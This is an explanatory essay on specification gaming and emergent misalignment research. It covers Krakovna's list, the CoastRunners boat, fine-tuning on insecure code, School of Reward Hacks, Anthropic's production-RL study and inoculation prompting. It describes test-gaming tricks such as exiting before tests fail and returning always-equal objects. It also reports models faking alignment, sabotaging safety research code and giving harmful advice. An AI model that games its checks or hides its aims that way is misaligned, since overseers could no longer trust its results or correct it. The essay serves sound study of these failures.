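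In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

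Leake distinguishes task failures, in which a plan doesn't achieve its goal, from expectation failures, in which the outcome is better or worse than predicted. CHEF's soggy broccoli was both. Judged only by its score, the boat's run was an expectation failure but not a task failure, because it did better than predicted. A case-based program that judged its plans by points would have stored the boat's behavior in the lagoon as a success.

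### A library of failures

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of such cases in 2018. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported that the list had grown to about 60 examples. They use "specification gaming" to mean much the same thing as reward hacking.

Entries in an archived copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* have a title, a short description, the original authors and source, sometimes a video, and often a credit for whoever passed the example on. In one entry, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. In another, a program for repairing faulty software had to make the software's output match a file of correct answers. The program deleted the file and made the software output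 nothing.

As a case library, this is easy to browse but hard to search, because the copy lists its entries alphabetically and has no column for why a failure happened or how anyone fixed it. Suppose a designer's new robot goes round in circles. The list includes a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for moving towards a goal, lost nothing for moving away, and learned to circle. That entry is near the boat's only because both titles begin with B. A soccer robot that earned rewards for touching the ball, and learned to vibrate against it, has a similar fault, but its entry is dozens of places further down.

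Krakovna and colleagues do discuss causes. Some failures come from rewards for intermediate steps, like the boat's targets. Others come from an incomplete description of the result. In one task, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Other failures come from mistakes in human feedback or bugs in a simulator. A library indexed by cause would come much closer to what Kolodner and Leake describe, because a designer needs to recognise the cause in her own project.

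The AI Incident Database lists the boat under AI system safety, failures and limitations, and labels it unintentional and "post-deployment". The second label is odd, since OpenAI's researchers were training the program for an internal benchmark. Such labels help people count incidents but wouldn't help anyone write a better reward.

### Can a failure be an exemplar?

An unexplained failure may suggest a problem to work on, but unlike Kuhn's exemplars, it doesn't show what a good answer looks like or how to get one.

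But two of the failures on Krakovna's list became part of a solved problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used the bicycle and the soccer robot to introduce a theorem about rewards for intermediate steps. They gave every situation s a number Φ(s), its "potential", and made the extra reward for moving from s to s′ equal to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), leaving aside a factor that discounts later rewards. They proved that an extra reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best.

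For the boat, Φ could be the distance covered along the course. The boat then earns 10 points for each tenth of the course it moves forward and loses 10 for each tenth it moves back. A circle ends where it began, so it earns nothing. If the boat instead earns 10 points for each of the three targets in the lagoon, every circle earns 30.

So a remedy for this type of failure was in print 17 years before the boat example. (OpenAI's researchers hadn't designed the rewards, which came with the game.) The theorem doesn't help with the Lego block, where the description of the final result was wrong. OpenAI suggested broader remedies, such as having programs imitate human players or learn from human feedback. Learning from human feedback soon led to another failure, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it thought it had grasped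 the object.

A failure can therefore work as an exemplar once someone has explained it in a way that applies to other cases. Alignment researchers have no such explanation for most of the ways large language models might go wrong. In 2025, however, they found failures they could produce at will, measure, and analyze part by part.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first of these, which didn't involve reward hacking, in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They took 6,000 requests for help with Python code, adapted from an earlier study of models with hidden triggers, and paired each with an answer containing an undisclosed security hole. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these pairs, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. One offered it a single wish, and another came from a bored user. About a fifth of its answers were misaligned, compared with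 none of the original model's. Across their tests, the retrained model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

Comparisons made this odd result useful to others, when it could easily have become one more entry on a list. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same kind of request, and on insecure answers to users who said they needed the code for teaching. Neither set had the effect. The second comparison was more revealing because the code was just as insecure, which suggested that the damage came from what the answers implied about the assistant that gave them.

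Other researchers could now keep most of the design and change one part. Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). They kept the test questions but replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues explain in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers to general questions, and that the new datasets were meant to avoid this. Models trained on the new datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, compared with 67 per cent with the insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

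Turner's datasets have since become standard material, so anyone with a proposed repair can test it on the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this with the risky financial data. Training a Llama model with 70 billion connections on that data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The repair takes a pattern associated with honesty from the original model and adds it to the misaligned model's internal activity. Two versions of the repair reduced the share to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

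Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI changed more parts of the design in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They kept Betley's requests for code and reused 44 test questions from the original study, but with a stricter grader. They also added bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, using 6,000 requests per field and matching sets of good advice. Bad advice in every field caused broad misalignment, while the good advice didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones.

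They also replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which addressed a reasonable doubt about the earlier results. Another language model had written the bad answers after being told to give wrong ones, so a model that learned to copy them might also have picked up the character behind them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, but misalignment still spread.

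Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is closer to what the bridge engineers had, since it explains why bad car advice might affect an answer about politics. It doesn't explain why training strengthened that pattern instead of teaching the model only to be wrong about cars.

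### Harmless cheating, then real training

Insecure code and bad advice are harmful in themselves. Mia Taylor, who had worked on Turner's study, joined Betley and others to ask whether harmless cheating would have the same effect. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), has over a thousand short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, with answers that exploit the grading method. If the grader counts certain keywords, for example, the answer is packed with them. Taylor and colleagues kept the earlier method of training on a narrow fault and testing on unrelated questions.

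The trained models also hacked other tasks. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a reward for themselves, they wrote one that gave high scores for anything. GPT-4.1 also wrote about becoming a dictator and encouraged a user to poison her husband, though not every trained model behaved this badly. The study connected the boat to the insecure code by suggesting that learning to game a score could affect how a model behaves when it isn't being scored.

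These models had learned to hack by copying examples, whereas the boat had found its own trick during training. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reproduce that kind of learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training, chosen because models could cheat on them. One trick was to end the program before any test could fail, so that the checker recorded a clean finish. Another was to return an object that counted as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The researchers told the model about the tricks beforehand, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training.

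Once the model had learned to cheat, its scores worsened on all the researchers' tests of misalignment, which included questions from Betley's study. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they gave it AI safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks.

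The remedy came from a control group in Betley's study, where training on the same bad code did no apparent damage if the user in the training examples had asked for it. In October 2025, two groups of researchers turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed a single line to tell the model that hacking was fine in this setting. It still hacked almost every time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

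Inoculation is a full analogical extension because the researchers carried over a solution as well as a problem. They also changed what the solution meant, using the teaching examples to check an explanation in the first study and as a treatment by the end of the year. Physicists reinterpreted Planck's law in a similar way, but over 25 years.

### What the usual questions missed

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. They kept the insecure code and the open questions, but gave the questions details that resembled the training data.

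When good examples were mixed with insecure code in its training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But a version trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to write each answer as a piece of text inside a line of Python. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2 per cent.

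In one dataset from a second experiment, a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These answers were also worse than anything in the recipes, so the model had learned more than to add poison to fish recipes.

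Later training on good examples gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt contained hints of code. These findings are compatible because the first team's questions contained no such hints. Researchers had reused those questions from study to study along with the rest of the design, so they kept failing to test for misalignment that depends on hints of code. Similarly, in work on modular addition, researchers kept using the Fourier transform, which showed them what the cases had in common.

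Dubiński and colleagues found that even the original control could produce misalignment. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples, it gave misaligned answers when told that a question was for educational purposes. Similarly, an inoculation prompt could set off the bad behaviour later, as could a prompt of similar form with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but persisted when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning, both of which are closer to how Anthropic trains its models. The remedies still reduced misalignment overall, and the researchers think developers may reasonably use them if they know about this weakness.

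*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) changed a different part. If inoculation works by persuading a model that hacking is compatible with being good, then teaching it that belief directly should work too. The researchers trained a model on invented documents expressing this belief. The model then stated it far more often, even in debate and under prompts meant to undermine it, and judged its own hacked answers less harshly. But the training did not protect the model from becoming misaligned when it learned to hack, whereas inoculation prompts brought misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to hack.

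### Do constructed cases resemble the failures that matter?

Nobody planned for the boat to find its lagoon, but in these later studies researchers made the models go wrong on purpose, often by training them on thousands of examples of a single fault and no good ones. A developer's training data is nothing like this. The worry is that we learn a lot from these studies about models that were deliberately made faulty, but little about the ones companies build.

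Some of the evidence for this objection comes from the same studies. In reward hacking on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Training on flawed human-written text also had little effect unless the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or had become slightly incoherent. Attempts in 2026 to repeat Anthropic's result with open models have also had mixed results. The models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was usually low, varied between runs, and hardly appeared in some experiments. Failed replications are also less likely to be published, as with the attempts to repeat Chi's study of physics problems.

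The test questions may also exaggerate the effect. Zhang and colleagues compared 24 of Betley's questions with hundreds of harmful requests and over 1,400 ordinary ones, and found that Betley's, in their original form, nearly always drew the most misaligned answers. A question about ruling the world invites villainous answers, and someone asking about a tax form would probably get misaligned answers much less often.

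Researchers who defend constructed cases often compare them with laboratory animals, which is where Turner's phrase "model organisms" comes from. A biologist can give a mouse with a tumour one treatment at a time and examine the result, even though a mouse isn't a patient. The comparison is only partly fair, because biologists can eventually check the mouse against patients, while alignment researchers can't yet check their models against the future systems they worry about. They have to base their case for the resemblance on how the failure arises. By that standard, Anthropic's study is better than its predecessors because it used real tasks and a real training method, though the hints about how to cheat are its least realistic part.

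Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on artificial text. They collected chemistry questions from a public website and trained models on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers. The downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, so the bad examples don't have to come from a language model. But the upvoted answers produced some too. Researchers may therefore be partly measuring the loss of earlier safety training, which almost any further training can cause. That can't be the whole explanation, because good advice and secure code had no such effect in the earlier studies.

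Dubiński and colleagues concede that their setup is small and artificial, but they think it bears on real training because real data is mixed. A few bad examples among many good ones could leave a fault that ordinary tests don't reveal. This would explain some of the negative results above. It is also a dangerously convenient explanation, since anyone who finds no misalignment can be told to keep looking for the trigger. But it can be tested, because it predicts that misalignment will appear in response to prompts that resemble the bad training examples. Someone could run that test on the open models that learned to cheat but otherwise seemed fine.

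Cases that researchers happened to come across aren't a fair sample either. Krakovna's list contains failures that people found clear and surprising enough to report, and many of them come from programs that could do only one thing. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, those programs usually found their tricks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they will be scored and then cheat on purpose. Someone who knew about reward hacking only from the boat and bicycle examples would have little idea what to expect from such a model.

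In some newer work, researchers try to combine the advantages of both kinds of case. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on some kinds of exploit and tested on others they had not seen. This at least shows whether the models have learned more than a fixed set of tricks. The team's next priority was to get a model to hack reliably during reinforcement learning, in what it calls a "semi-realistic" environment.
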